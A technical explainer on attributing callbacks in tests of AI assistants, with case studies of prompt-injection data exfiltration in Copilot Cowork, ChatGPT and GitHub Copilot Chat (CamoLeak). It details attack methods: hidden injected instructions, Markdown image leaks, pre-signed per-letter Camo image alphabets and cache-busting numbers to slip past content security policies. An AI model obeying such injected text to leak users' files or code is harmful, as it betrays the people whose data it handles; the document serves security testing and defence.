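# Identifying which component of an AI product sent a request to a test server

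## What a callback record shows and who may have sent it

Callback testing checks whether software sends data to places it should not. The tester runs a listener, a server that records every web request or name lookup reaching it, and puts an address on that server somewhere the software will read it. A request or lookup that reaches the listener because of the test is a callback. The method predates AI assistants. *Introducing Burp Collaborator* (Stuttard, 2015) presents a listener for testing ordinary web applications, where a flaw may cause the application to contact an outside server without leaving a trace in its responses. Testers now also use the method on assistants that read email, search company files and open web pages for a user.

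A callback shows that something connected to the listener, but identifying the sender is harder. An AI product consists of many components, often run by different companies. The user's browser, an image server, the AI company's own machines or a chat app could each have requested the same address. Which of them sent the request determines whose details leaked and who has to fix the flaw.

### The fields of a log entry

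The log entry below is invented and has a shortened user agent. Its IP addresses come from blocks that *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists as reserved for examples, so they belong to nobody and should not appear on the public internet.

```
Time             2026-12-02 14:07:31 UTC
Source address   203.0.113.45
Protocol         HTTP/1.1 over TLS
Request          GET /t/7hq2m9xk.png?v=heron-4471
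Host             listener.example
User-Agent       Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ...
                 Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Referer          (absent)
Cookie           (absent)
X-Forwarded-For  198.51.100.7
```

The recorded time comes from the listener's own clock, and the tester compares it with the time they sent a question or opened an answer. Even after a long gap, that action may have caused the callback. Kettle (2017), in *Cracking the Lens*, planted callback addresses in his traffic to many websites. Some callbacks came after three minutes, others came after several hours, and in one case they came every 24 hours.

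The source address is the IP address the callback arrives from. It is only useful if the listener is connected directly to the internet. A server behind a load balancer, reverse proxy or cache logs the intermediary's address instead of the client's, according to documentation from the software company Ping Identity (2019).

The protocol field shows that this was a web request over an encrypted connection. A client normally has to look up the listener's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) before making such a request, so Stuttard's listener would typically record a lookup followed by a request. A lookup alone suggests that something blocked outbound web traffic. It also provides much less evidence about the sender, because it contains a host name but no path or headers, and its source address usually belongs to a DNS server acting on the client's behalf.

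The `7hq2m9xk` in the request line is a token, a random string that the tester used only for this test. Kettle started without tokens, putting the same address into all his browser traffic, and got so many callbacks that he struggled to tell which website had caused each one. Public servers also get unrelated visitors, any of which could have sent a request without the token. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, put up 20 new websites, submitted them to search engines, and counted between 313 and 674 distinct visitors on each, most of them bots.

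The token's position in the address also matters. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how AI search services download pages, and matched requests to questions using only the time and a tag in each address. Anthropic's fetcher removed some marketing parameters, such as `utm_content` and `fbclid`, before downloading, so a token placed there would have been lost. Reusing an address is also a mistake, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered later questions from stored copies of a page, even across accounts. A second test with the same address may therefore produce no callback even though the assistant has read the page.

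The other value in the request line, `heron-4471`, is a made-up phrase that the tester put in a test mailbox. Its presence in the log means private data left the mailbox.

The remaining lines are headers, which the client writes. IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web requests, makes the client responsible for constructing the whole message. The client identifies itself in the user agent, here as a Chrome browser on Windows. Referer gives the page that led to the request, if the client discloses it, and Stuttard notes that it can reveal the location of an internal page that the tester can't access. A cookie would be a value that the listener had given to the same browser on an earlier visit.

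X-Forwarded-For needs more care because any client can add this header. Some relays use it to pass on the requester's address. A relay is a server that fetches an address on behalf of another component, so the listener records the relay's address instead of the requester's. A support page by the software company Red Hat, *Source peer IP address is no longer printed in access log*, shows a private address appearing in a server's log after someone typed it into the header with an ordinary command-line tool. In the invented entry, 198.51.100.7 may be the user's real address or a made-up one.

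### How private data gets into a web address

A web address can carry data, and servers commonly log the full address of every request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by getting the assistant to request an address on the attacker's server with private data added to the end, such as an email address or a document title. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. The user may notice nothing, since the request can happen in the background when an image loads or an app previews a link.

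Attackers usually get the assistant to do this through prompt injection, in which the assistant reads text placed in material such as an email, a web page or a customer enquiry and follows it as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison describes one version, which he calls Markdown exfiltration, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The assistant's answer includes an image written in Markdown, the simple formatting language that chat windows use. The image's address contains the stolen data, so displaying the answer is enough to send the data.

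Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to his blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI showed little interest at the time. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a website's list of the hosts from which the browser may load images and other content. If an answer contains an image from an unlisted host, the browser does not request it.

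W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, recommends CSP as an extra layer of defence, not the first. Willison describes two cases that show why. Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce assistant still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. In an attack they named ForcedLeak, researchers registered the domain and received customer data in their server logs. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the policy allowed every host under a Microsoft Teams domain, and one of those hosts would forward a request to any address it was given.

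A CSP also governs only what a page loads in the browser. It has no effect on a server at the AI company that opens the same address. So if the chat page's policy excludes the listener and a callback arrives anyway, either the policy has a gap or the request did not come from that page.

AI companies have also added server-side restrictions that can prevent callbacks a tester expects. According to OpenAI's post, its agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. An address with a new token will fail this check, and the agent will then either look for another website or show the user a warning. Chen and colleagues nevertheless got OpenAI's search service to fetch newly created addresses when the question contained them. Testers should therefore record whether an address came from the user or from planted material,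 because the same product may treat the two differently.

### Who wrote the address, what set off the request, and what connected

The invented entry alone is not enough to conclude that the assistant sent the mailbox data to the listener, though it is easy to read it that way. That conclusion combines three questions, and a single log line doesn't contain enough information to answer any of them completely.

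The requested address can help show which component wrote it. The tester wrote the part with the token, but `heron-4471` was only in the mailbox, so something with access to the mailbox must have completed the address. If the log showed the token with an empty value, it would be more likely that a scanner or crawler had found the planted text and requested the address unchanged. Product rules can narrow this down further. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by Willison, Claude's web fetch tool can open addresses that have already appeared in the conversation but not ones that Claude has composed. A callback containing newly assembled data would therefore suggest that a different component sent the request or that the tool's check has a flaw.

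The log does not record what triggered the request. The trigger could be a browser rendering an answer, a user clicking a link, a message appearing in a chat channel, or the assistant opening a page on its own. To tell these apart, the tester has to separate them in time, for example by asking the question, leaving the answer unopened for ten minutes and then opening it. One trigger can also produce several callbacks, so six lines in a log may come from one leak. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's service sent a median of six requests per question, and OpenAI's repeated its request when the server returned certain errors.

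The third question is which fetcher connected, the fetcher being the component that itself made contact with the listener. There are five main candidates:

- The user's browser or chat app can load an image or page directly, from whatever network the user is on.
- An image proxy is a relay that downloads images for a website so that readers' browsers do not contact the image's host.
- The AI company's browsing service consists of its own servers that open web pages for the assistant.
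- A chat platform's preview bot fetches a page in order to show its title, text and picture next to a link, and the security company PromptArmor points out that this makes the same type of request as a click without anyone clicking.
- Code that the assistant writes and runs can contact the listener from the AI company's machines or from the user's computer, depending on where it runs.

Other senders turn up less often. Seiden and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 chatbots for which they got results repeated content that only a search engine's crawler had received, so the chatbot's owner may never have contacted the site. Chen and colleagues reached some models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. When they used one Claude model, the requests came from Anthropic's fetcher, but when they used another, the requests came from OpenRouter's own. Kettle sent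 test requests to a Russian mail service and got callbacks from a small group of addresses belonging to BT, his own internet provider, which was intercepting traffic to certain sites in order to block them.

Fixing the component that writes an address is different from fixing the one that fetches it. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce corrected its CSP, which controls what the browser may fetch, and separately stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

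### Which evidence a sender can fake

The fields differ greatly in how much effort it takes to falsify them. The table runs roughly from hardest to easiest.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Source address of a completed TCP connection | Whoever receives traffic at that address | Control of the address, or of a point on the route to it |
| Host name confirmed in both directions | The address holder and the domain owner | Control of both |
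| Unique token | The tester | Having seen the planted address |
| Cookie with a random value set earlier | The listener, then the browser | Copying the cookie |
| Arrival time | The sender, within limits | Waiting |
| User agent, Referer, X-Forwarded-For | The client | Typing different text |

The source address ranks first because a sender cannot use an invented one to open a connection over TCP, the protocol that carries most web requests. After the client sends a first packet, the listener replies to the claimed source address with an unpredictable number, which the client must acknowledge before the exchange can continue. A sender who invented the address never receives that number. This exchange does not show whether the machine at the source address was acting for itself or as a relay.

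The user agent ranks last because AI companies' own fetchers do not always identify themselves. Willison recorded the Claude app's fetcher identifying itself as Claude-User, but xAI's fetcher presented itself to Chen and colleagues as a browser on a Mac. Seiden and colleagues found that six of the 18 chatbots they tested returned content collected under ordinary browser names. Kettle received a callback from Netflix whose user agent described an iPhone with a type of processor iPhones do not use. Contradictions like this can expose a false name, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found similar mismatches in the headers that AI web agents send.

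A request from an AI service can also come from what looks like a home internet address. Chen and colleagues counted 7,774 addresses behind 8,286 requests from xAI's service, spread over about 1,260 networks. Of the 100 requests they checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone companies and 38 from hosting providers. Someone who saw one such entry, with its browser name and consumer network, could easily conclude that a person had opened the page. In an authorised test, testers can guard against this mistake by recording the test computer's public IP address beforehand and comparing it with the source address of the request.

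Cryptographic signatures on requests, such as Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, would be stronger evidence of the sender's identity than any header in the table, but only when the sender uses them.

### Finding the owner of a source address

Five regional registries allocate IP addresses and publish who holds each block. A tester can query them with `whois`, a standard command-line tool, or through a registry's website. Public databases also give the autonomous system number (ASN) of an address, which identifies the network that announces it to the rest of the internet. Seiden and colleagues used ASNs to check for impostors. Whenever a chatbot repeated content the site had served to a visitor calling itself Googlebot, that visitor had come from Google's main network, so they concluded that it really was Googlebot.

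Such a lookup gives the name of a network, which is often not the name of the company whose product made the request. All the OpenAI requests that Chen and colleagues identified came from a network owned by Microsoft, and Anthropic's came from networks owned by Google and Amazon. A tester who relied only on the owner's name would attribute ChatGPT's requests to Microsoft and some of Claude's to Google, and both companies have their own assistants. Cloud companies also rent machines to anyone, so another tester may have sent the request.

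Reverse DNS, which turns an address into a host name, can be more specific. By itself it is weak evidence, because whoever controls the address block chooses the name. Kettle came across servers whose reverse DNS records made them look like part of Google's infrastructure. The remedy is to check the name in the other direction, and Google gives the steps for requests that claim to be from its crawlers:

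1. Look up the host name for the source address. For 66.249.66.1, this gives `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`.
2. Check that the name ends in a domain that Google uses for this purpose.
3. Look up the address for that host name.
4. Check that it matches the original source address, as it does here.

An impostor can set the reverse DNS record for its IP address to a Google domain name, but it can't make that name resolve to its address, because only Google controls where its domain names resolve.

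Even a confirmed name may not identify the product that sent the request. According to Google's guidance, fetchers that Google controls have names under google.com, while requests from names under gae.googleusercontent.com can come from a customer's website running on Google's cloud. Both kinds of name pass the two-way check. Some companies also publish the addresses that particular services use, which can narrow the answer further.

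### What the request exposed, and to whom

Exposure has three parts that vary independently. The first is the data in the address. Once the request arrives, that data is in the listener's log, whatever the listener sends back. If the data is part of the host name, a DNS lookup alone exposes it.

The second part is the requester's IP address, device details and cookies. If 203.0.113.45 is the office connection of the person using the assistant, the listener's operator learns roughly where that person works and what kind of computer they have, and could recognise the browser later if it accepts a cookie. If the address belongs to an image proxy, the operator learns much less about the person, unless the request includes a truthful X-Forwarded-For header. The proxy doesn't change the first part, because it delivers `heron-4471` just as a browser would.

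The third part is whose network could have logged or blocked the request. When a browser on a company laptop loads the image, the company may see the traffic. TLS hides the path, so a basic firewall log would show the listener's name but not the mailbox phrase, which may still be enough for an investigation. The firewall can also block connections to unknown hosts. The company can do neither when the AI company's servers make the request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which ChatGPT sent data from a user's mailbox out of OpenAI's own cloud, where only OpenAI could have blocked the outgoing request. Radware stresses that the affected organisation would have had no suspicious traffic to inspect at its boundary.

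The source address cannot identify the victim in a case like that. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a page for companies that want to allow requests from its products, says that a matching address identifies an OpenAI-operated network, not a specific user or workspace. To connect the callback to an account, the tester needs the token and a record of which account received that token.

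## Copilot Cowork: images loaded when the user opens a message

Microsoft Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that reads a user's files and messages and carries out tasks with that user's permissions. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how an attacker could use it to steal documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat app. But PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages immediately when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change this. These messages could contain images from any website, and opening a message caused requests for its images.

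The demonstration had five steps:

1. The test user uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for the agent. Five of its 81 lines were a prompt injection.
2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and the agent used the skill.
3. Cowork collected pre-authenticated download links for the user's files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file.
4. Cowork added the links to the addresses of images and posted the images in a Teams message to the user.
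5. The user opened Teams, and the attacker's server received the links.

The attack worked in all five trials, with Cowork choosing automatically between two Claude models. When PromptArmor selected the stronger model, Opus 4.7, Cowork leaked more files, including every document from earlier Cowork sessions that week. Cowork's activity view showed that it had posted to Teams but never displayed the message's content.

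### Which program fetched the images

Cowork wrote the image URLs, and the user triggered the requests by opening the message. PromptArmor does not say which program then connected to the attacker's server. It could have been the user's Teams app or a Microsoft server that loads images for the app. If it was the app, the listener would record the user's public IP address and the user agent of the app or browser. If it was a Microsoft server, the listener would record a Microsoft IP address and whatever headers that server sends.

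Cowork itself probably did not send the requests, since the links leaked only when the user opened Teams. It also runs entirely in Microsoft's cloud, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), so its requests would not come from the user's computer. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw in which a Microsoft file-syncing service sent the requests, until Microsoft mitigated the problem in August 2026.

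Other published reports about Teams suggest that a Microsoft server fetched the images. *Image Gateway in html messages in Webclient fails to load images* (ruhancomh, 2024) describes an app that posted images to Teams chats with HTML image tags, which PromptArmor's demonstration also used. The browser's network log showed that the Teams web client requested each image from `us-prod.asyncgw.teams.microsoft.com`, with the original address attached as a parameter. With this arrangement, the image's host receives a request from Microsoft and none from the reader's browser.

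Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) describes similar handling of link preview thumbnails and a way around it. The researchers could alter a message as it was sent to make the Android app load a thumbnail directly from any domain, which exposed the reader's IP address and user agent. Microsoft closed the report without a patch in April 2021, but the leak seemed to be gone when the researchers retested it that December. A proxied load is likely for messages posted by Cowork but unconfirmed, because neither source covers them.

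PromptArmor also names Outlook, where the component that loads the images depends on the version. Microsoft's *Set-OwaMailboxPolicy*, a reference page for administrators of its hosted email service, says that external images load through an Outlook image proxy by default. If an administrator turns the proxy off, the web browser loads them. The classic desktop version appears to download images itself, since a Microsoft support page explains how to make it ask the user to log in when a proxy server requires authentication for image downloads.

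For a web client, testers can find out what fetched the image by opening the message while the browser's developer tools record network traffic. If a request goes directly to the listener, the browser fetched the image. If the only related request goes to a Microsoft host and contains the listener's address, Microsoft's server is relaying the request. For a desktop or phone app, the test network's firewall log can provide the same information.

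### The ChatGPT image leak of 2023

Attackers were using images to extract data from chatbots three years before the Cowork report. Samoilenko, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, described an attack in which a script on a malicious website added instructions to text that a user copied. If the user pasted the text into ChatGPT without noticing the instructions, the answer ended with a transparent one-pixel image whose address contained data from the chat. The instructions could also make ChatGPT add an image to every later answer, so that each new question leaked too. The method was unreliable because the model's output varied. Samoilenko found it easy to extract recent questions and code but very difficult to extract passwords.

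*Bing Chat*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that in this kind of attack the user's browser fetches the image from its host without a click.

OpenAI began to address the problem in December 2023, about eight months after Rehberger reported it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the change. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe`. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the browser did not request the image. The iOS app lacked the check at the time because each app had to perform it separately.

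The check also let some data through. Rehberger prepared 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He used two of those to send the word "hi" to his server. Embrace The Red later noted that browsers make this method harder because they cache images and may send requests out of order. Because of caching, a repeated letter may produce no second callback.

OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025. The current rule relies on an index of public addresses and is meant to keep private data out of the addresses that ChatGPT loads, but it does not stop every image. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, reports that ChatGPT displayed images planted in a web page after a Firefox user asked for a summary of that page. Although the images had fixed addresses containing no chat data, the attacker could still learn when someone opened the answer.

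Permiso says the victim's IP address and user agent leaked too, but attributes the request to "the chatgpt.com renderer (or the user's browser)". The victim's IP address would leak only if the browser made the request.

### Headers that a browser sends with an image request

Modern browsers add Fetch Metadata headers, which describe the purpose of a request. `Sec-Fetch-Dest` gives the intended use of the content, such as an image or a document. `Sec-Fetch-Mode` gives the type of request, and `Sec-Fetch-Site` gives the relationship between the page that caused the request and the site receiving it. In the examples in W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers*, these values differ between an image load and a clicked link. The table lists the values for requests to a listener on an outside domain.

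| Field | Image loaded by the browser | Link clicked in a web page | Image fetched by a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | User's connection | User's connection | Proxy's network |
| User agent | Full browser string | Full browser string | Chosen by the proxy |
| `Sec-Fetch-Dest` | `image` | `document` | Absent unless the proxy adds it |
| `Sec-Fetch-Mode` | `no-cors` | `navigate` | Absent unless the proxy adds it |
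| `Sec-Fetch-Site` | `cross-site` | `cross-site` | Absent unless the proxy adds it |
| `Sec-Fetch-User` | Absent | `?1` | Absent unless the proxy adds it |

If the user pastes the address into the address bar or opens a bookmark, `Sec-Fetch-Site` is `none`, according to http.dev's *Sec-Fetch-Site*. If a planted image is requested with `Sec-Fetch-Dest: document` and `Sec-Fetch-User: ?1`, that suggests someone opened the address as a page, not that the chat window loaded it automatically.

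The listener must use HTTPS, because browsers leave these headers out of ordinary unencrypted requests. Versions before Chrome 80, Firefox 90 and Safari 16.4 don't send them at all, according to web-platform-dx's *Fetch metadata request headers*. An HTTPS request with a current Chrome user agent but no Fetch Metadata headers probably came from something else, or passed through a relay that removed them.

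Chrome, Edge and related browsers also send client hints, headers that give the browser's brand and main version, the operating system, and whether the device is a phone. These should agree with the user agent. Firefox and Safari do not send client hints, so missing hints matter only when the user agent names a browser that sends them.

The referrer can identify the site that displayed the image. When a request goes to a different site, current browsers by default shorten the referrer to the origin. For an image in a ChatGPT answer, that would be `https://chatgpt.com/`, without the address of the conversation. The site can also set a policy that removes the referrer. Mail programs often have no web page to report, so you can infer little from a missing referrer when the image is in an email.

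A command-line program can copy all of these headers, although JavaScript in a web page cannot set the `Sec-Fetch` ones. Requestly's *Sec-Fetch-Dest* also advertises a browser extension that changes them. Automated browsers don't need to copy the headers. According to http.dev's *Sec-Fetch-Mode*, the main search crawlers omit `Sec-Fetch-Mode`, but crawlers built on a browser engine send it with the value `navigate` when they request a page. A full set of consistent headers is therefore good evidence of a browser engine but weak evidence that a person is using it.

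Some fetchers don't use a browser's user agent. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* includes a log line from September 2023 in which chat data arrived with an empty referrer and the user agent ChatGPT-User, a name OpenAI uses for its own fetcher. That combination suggests the request came from an OpenAI server.

### Gateways, VPNs, relays and image proxies

Even when the user's browser makes the request, the listener may not record the user's address. Many companies send web traffic through a gateway, so the listener records an address shared by an office or belonging to a security provider. A VPN replaces the user's address with that of its exit server. Apple's iCloud Private Relay sends Safari traffic through two relays run by different companies, so that neither company can see both the user's address and the site they are visiting. All three normally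 leave the browser's headers in place. The log then shows an ordinary browser on an unexpected network, as it would for an automated browser in a data centre. Recording the test computer's public address beforehand helps to distinguish the two.

An image proxy replaces a request's headers as well as its source address. Open-Xchange's *External Image Proxy deprecated* explains how one worked in the company's webmail software. The mail server replaced each external image URL in a message with a URL of its own. When the reader's browser requested that URL, the server downloaded the original image and passed it back, so the browser never contacted the image's host. Gmail loads images through Google's servers, and GitHub has a proxy for images on its own site, which matters in the CamoLeak case.

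Some proxies download images whether or not anyone opens the message. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, for example, does this in the background after a message arrives, and hides the reader's IP address. A callback from such a system shows that the message reached a mailbox, but not that the user read it.

### The delay between sending and opening

If opening a message triggers the request, the request may reach the test server hours after Cowork posts the message. A tester who stopped watching when Cowork finished its task would then wrongly record a pass. Cowork can run scheduled tasks while the user is away, which makes long gaps more likely. The delay may limit the damage if the download links expire before the user opens the message.

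The callback may be delayed again after the user opens the message. Classic Outlook does not download pictures automatically unless the user changes its settings, according to Microsoft's *Block or unblock automatic picture downloads in classic Outlook email messages*, so the callback may come only when the user selects Download Pictures. Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for Windows load external images only from safe senders by default, according to Microsoft's *RM565862* (2026). Cowork sends mail under the user's own identity, so the tester should check whether the mailbox counts the user's own address as safe. On phones, users can block all external images, load them all, or load them only from safe senders, an option added under Microsoft's *MC1260700* (2026).

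A callback that arrives before the user opens the message has another cause, such as a proxy that fetches images early, a mail scanner or the agent itself. The tester can check by sending a similar message with a new token, without using the agent. If that message also produces an early callback, the mail system is the likely cause.

The person who opens the content may not be the one whose data leaks. In PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, a customer-checking app blocked an answer containing a malicious image, so the image didn't load on the app user's screen. When a developer later opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the image and the customer's data went to the attacker. If the developer's browser loaded the image directly, the request containing the customer's passport and financial details would have come from the developer's address. OpenAI reopened the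 report in January 2026 and said it was working on a fix.

### What the attacker and the user's company can see

In the Cowork attack, the attacker gets the download links whether the image loads directly or through a proxy. A direct load also exposes the user's IP address and device details, and it leaves a trace in the company's DNS and firewall logs when the user opens the message. If the company's gateway decrypts web traffic, its log may contain the stolen links.

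When an image loads through the proxy, a basic firewall log would show only ordinary Teams traffic. But the gateway address that ruhancomh published contains the original image address, so a company that decrypts its Teams traffic could search requests to the gateway for unfamiliar hosts.

The attacker downloads the files in a separate step, directly from Microsoft, so the transfer never crosses the user's network. PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk in Cowork's design and reported no fix. It recommends that administrators block file downloads on sensitive SharePoint sites, where companies store shared documents, so that Cowork cannot obtain the links. This considerably restricts users, who can then open those files only in a browser and cannot download, print or sync them. Microsoft could also require approval for messages that Cowork sends to its own user, or block external images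 in them.

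## CamoLeak: requests that arrived from GitHub's image proxy

PromptArmor's report on Cowork does not establish which program fetched the images. For CamoLeak, a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, the researcher published the full path of the image requests. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in projects called repositories, and Copilot Chat is its assistant for questions about that code. *CamoLeak*, a report by the software security company Legit Security, describes how an attacker could use the assistant to copy text out of another user's private repositories. The user's browser requested a series of images through Camo, GitHub's image proxy, and Camo fetched them from the attacker's server.

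### How Camo fetches an image

GitHub built Camo in 2010 because many of the images users embedded were unencrypted, which made browsers show warnings on GitHub's encrypted pages. In 2014 it began sending encrypted images through Camo too. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* gives privacy as one reason, since outside sites would no longer receive the reader's browser information.

An image in a README, the introductory page of a repository, reaches the reader in five steps:

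1. A user saves a page containing the address of an image on an outside server.
2. GitHub computes an HMAC of that address and replaces the address with a longer one at `camo.githubusercontent.com`, which includes the HMAC as a signature.
3. A reader opens the page, and the reader's browser requests the image from Camo.
4. Camo computes the HMAC again and compares it with the one in the request. If they differ, Camo does not fetch the image.
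5. If they match, Camo downloads the image from the outside server and passes it to the browser.

An HMAC is a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Changing any character of the text changes the code, and only someone with the key can compute the new one. This signature therefore stops people from using Camo to fetch whatever address they like.

According to the documentation for *camo*, the open-source version of GitHub's proxy, a signed address can take the form `<digest>/<image-url>`. The digest is the HMAC, and the image address is written in hexadecimal, two digits per character, which anyone can decode. For example, `68747470733a2f2f6c697374656e65722e6578616d706c65` stands for `https://listener.example`. A tester who finds a Camo address in the browser's network log can decode it to see whether it leads to the listener.

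A valid signature shows only that GitHub processed the address. It does not restrict the address to one page or reader, and GitHub warns in its help pages that anyone who receives a Camo address may view the image.

### How signed addresses got past the CSP

Legit Security's researcher opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code in a repository, and put a prompt injection in its description. He wrote the injection as a hidden comment, which GitHub does not display on the page. The repository's owner received the usual notification, without the hidden text. When a different user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It had the same permissions as that user, so it could read the user's private repositories.

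In an early version of the attack, Copilot added the private text to the end of a link, which the user had to click. An image would have removed the need for a click, but GitHub's CSP blocked images from hosts that GitHub did not own. The policy allowed images from Camo, but Copilot could not put stolen text into a Camo address because it did not have the key to sign the new address.

The researcher solved this by creating an image address on his own server for each letter and symbol and getting them all signed in advance. He submitted the addresses as Markdown to GitHub's API, which returned a signed Camo address for each, and included the whole set in the hidden comment. Copilot then spelled out the private text by placing the matching images in order, and the browser requested them from Camo with valid signatures. The researcher's server answered each request with a transparent one-pixel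 image, so the user saw nothing unusual.

Like Rehberger's 2023 method against ChatGPT, this is slow, because a 40-character password takes 40 requests. Legit Security still used it to extract the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. The researcher also had Copilot search the user's code for "AWS_KEY", which can mark a password for Amazon's cloud service, and send him the result.

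The CSP worked as written, but it allowed a host that fetches content from other hosts. The policy in EchoLeak had the same weakness because it allowed a Teams host, as did the policy in SearchLeak because it allowed Bing.

### Severity, dates and fix

Legit Security found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it through HackerOne, a service that passes security reports to companies. It rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which counts as critical. GitHub told Legit Security that it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August. The public report was published on 8 October, according to *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, names the researcher as Omer Mayraz.

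Some later coverage of CamoLeak contains errors. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* gives it the identifier CVE-2025-59145. That identifier belongs to malware in the JavaScript package color-name, according to *CVE-2025-59145 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. VPNCentral also says in its headline that hackers exploited the flaw, but Legit Security describes only its own demonstration.

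GitHub fixed this by disabling all images in Copilot Chat, so the chat no longer caused browsers to request images from Camo. The proxy could still serve images in READMEs and comments.

Blocking only images from untrusted domains would probably not have stopped CamoLeak, because its images came from GitHub's own domain. GitHub had used that fix for an earlier image leak in the VS Code version of the assistant, which Willison describes in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. Removing images does not address the early version of the attack, in which the user clicks a link, and Legit Security mentions no change to how Copilot treats hidden comments.

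### What the listener records

Legit Security's report includes no log lines, so the following log is invented. It shows what a tester might see if Copilot leaked the word "otter" from a private test repository.

```
14:07:31.204  203.0.113.80  GET /7hq2/o.png  github-camo
14:07:31.362  203.0.113.80  GET /7hq2/t.png  github-camo
14:07:31.371  203.0.113.80  GET /7hq2/t.png  github-camo
14:07:31.518  203.0.113.80  GET /7hq2/e.png  github-camo
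14:07:31.530  203.0.113.80  GET /7hq2/r.png  github-camo
```

No single line contains private data. The tester wrote all the addresses and GitHub signed them, so any one of these requests could have come from someone who had only found the list. A scanner that found the list would probably request each address once, in the order listed, whereas five requests that spell a word stored only in the private repository suggest that something with access to that repository chose them. Letters may arrive out of order, so a long, distinctive phrase is better evidence than a short word.

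The last column is the user agent. By default, the open-source code puts `Camo Asset Proxy` and a version number in both the User-Agent header and the Via header, which identifies relays. The proxy's operator can change this text with one setting. Botcrawl's *GitHub Camo* and Temso's *GitHub Camo*, entries in two directories of web bots, give the current user agent as `github-camo`. This is weak evidence, because Botcrawl marks the identity as unverified and describes Camo as a link preview bot, whereas GitHub describes it as an image proxy.

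The source address may not show whether a request came from Camo either. GitHub publishes lists of its IP addresses. *REST API endpoints for meta data* shows separate lists for web, webhooks, Copilot and several other services, but none named after Camo. GitHub also says that the lists are not exhaustive and change from time to time, so an address that appears in none of them could still be Camo's. Looking up the owner of the address may produce another company's name, since GitHub ran Camo on Heroku, a hosting service, when the documentation for the open-source code was written, according to that documentation.

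A match with a published range can also be misleading. The `actions` list covers machines where GitHub runs customers' code. A customer could send a request from one of them with the user agent `github-camo`, and the log would show a GitHub address and the expected name even though Camo didn't send the request.

The tester can get better evidence by making Camo send a request. They put an image with a new token in the README of a test repository, open the page and record the callback. They can then compare the suspicious requests with the callback's user agent, Via header and network, which show what Camo's requests look like at that time.

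How a fetcher handles redirects and slow responses can also help identify it. By default, Camo's open-source code follows up to four redirects, waits up to ten seconds for an image and accepts images of up to 5,242,880 bytes. Operators can change these limits, and GitHub's live service may run different code by now, because Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the public repository as archived and last updated in April 2021. If the listener redirects the request to another address on the same server, one image will produce at least two log lines.

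Camo's requests should contain little about the reader. *GitHub Profile Views Counter*, the documentation for a tool that counts visits with an embedded image, says the tool cannot obtain a visitor's username, user agent or IP address because every image goes through Camo. A similar but separate proxy, go-camo, passes on the reader's preferred language by default but not the X-Forwarded-For header, according to the Go package directory pkg.go.dev. A language setting in a callback may therefore come from the reader even though the source address does not.

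### How caching hides requests

Camo keeps copies of images, and GitHub also distributes them through a content delivery network, a group of servers that store copies close to readers. When a stored copy is available, the browser loads that copy and the listener receives no new request. The copies are shared, so one person's visit can prevent another's from producing a request.

This matters when each image stands for a letter. Suppose the listener allows its images to be stored and the assistant leaks "otter". The second "t" comes from a stored copy, so the log shows only "oter". If a second test then leaks "trout" with the same set of addresses, Camo already has every letter except "u". The log gains only one line, although the assistant has leaked the whole word again. A tester who expected five requests could easily dismiss that line as noise.

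Legit Security's researcher avoided this problem by having Copilot add a new random number to the end of each Camo address. In the open-source design, the signature covers only the original image's address, so the added number leaves the signature valid, but the caches treat the longer address as new. The number probably never reached the researcher's server, because Camo fetches the original address it decodes. If Camo had passed the number on, the attacker could have put the stolen text in its place and would not have needed an alphabet.

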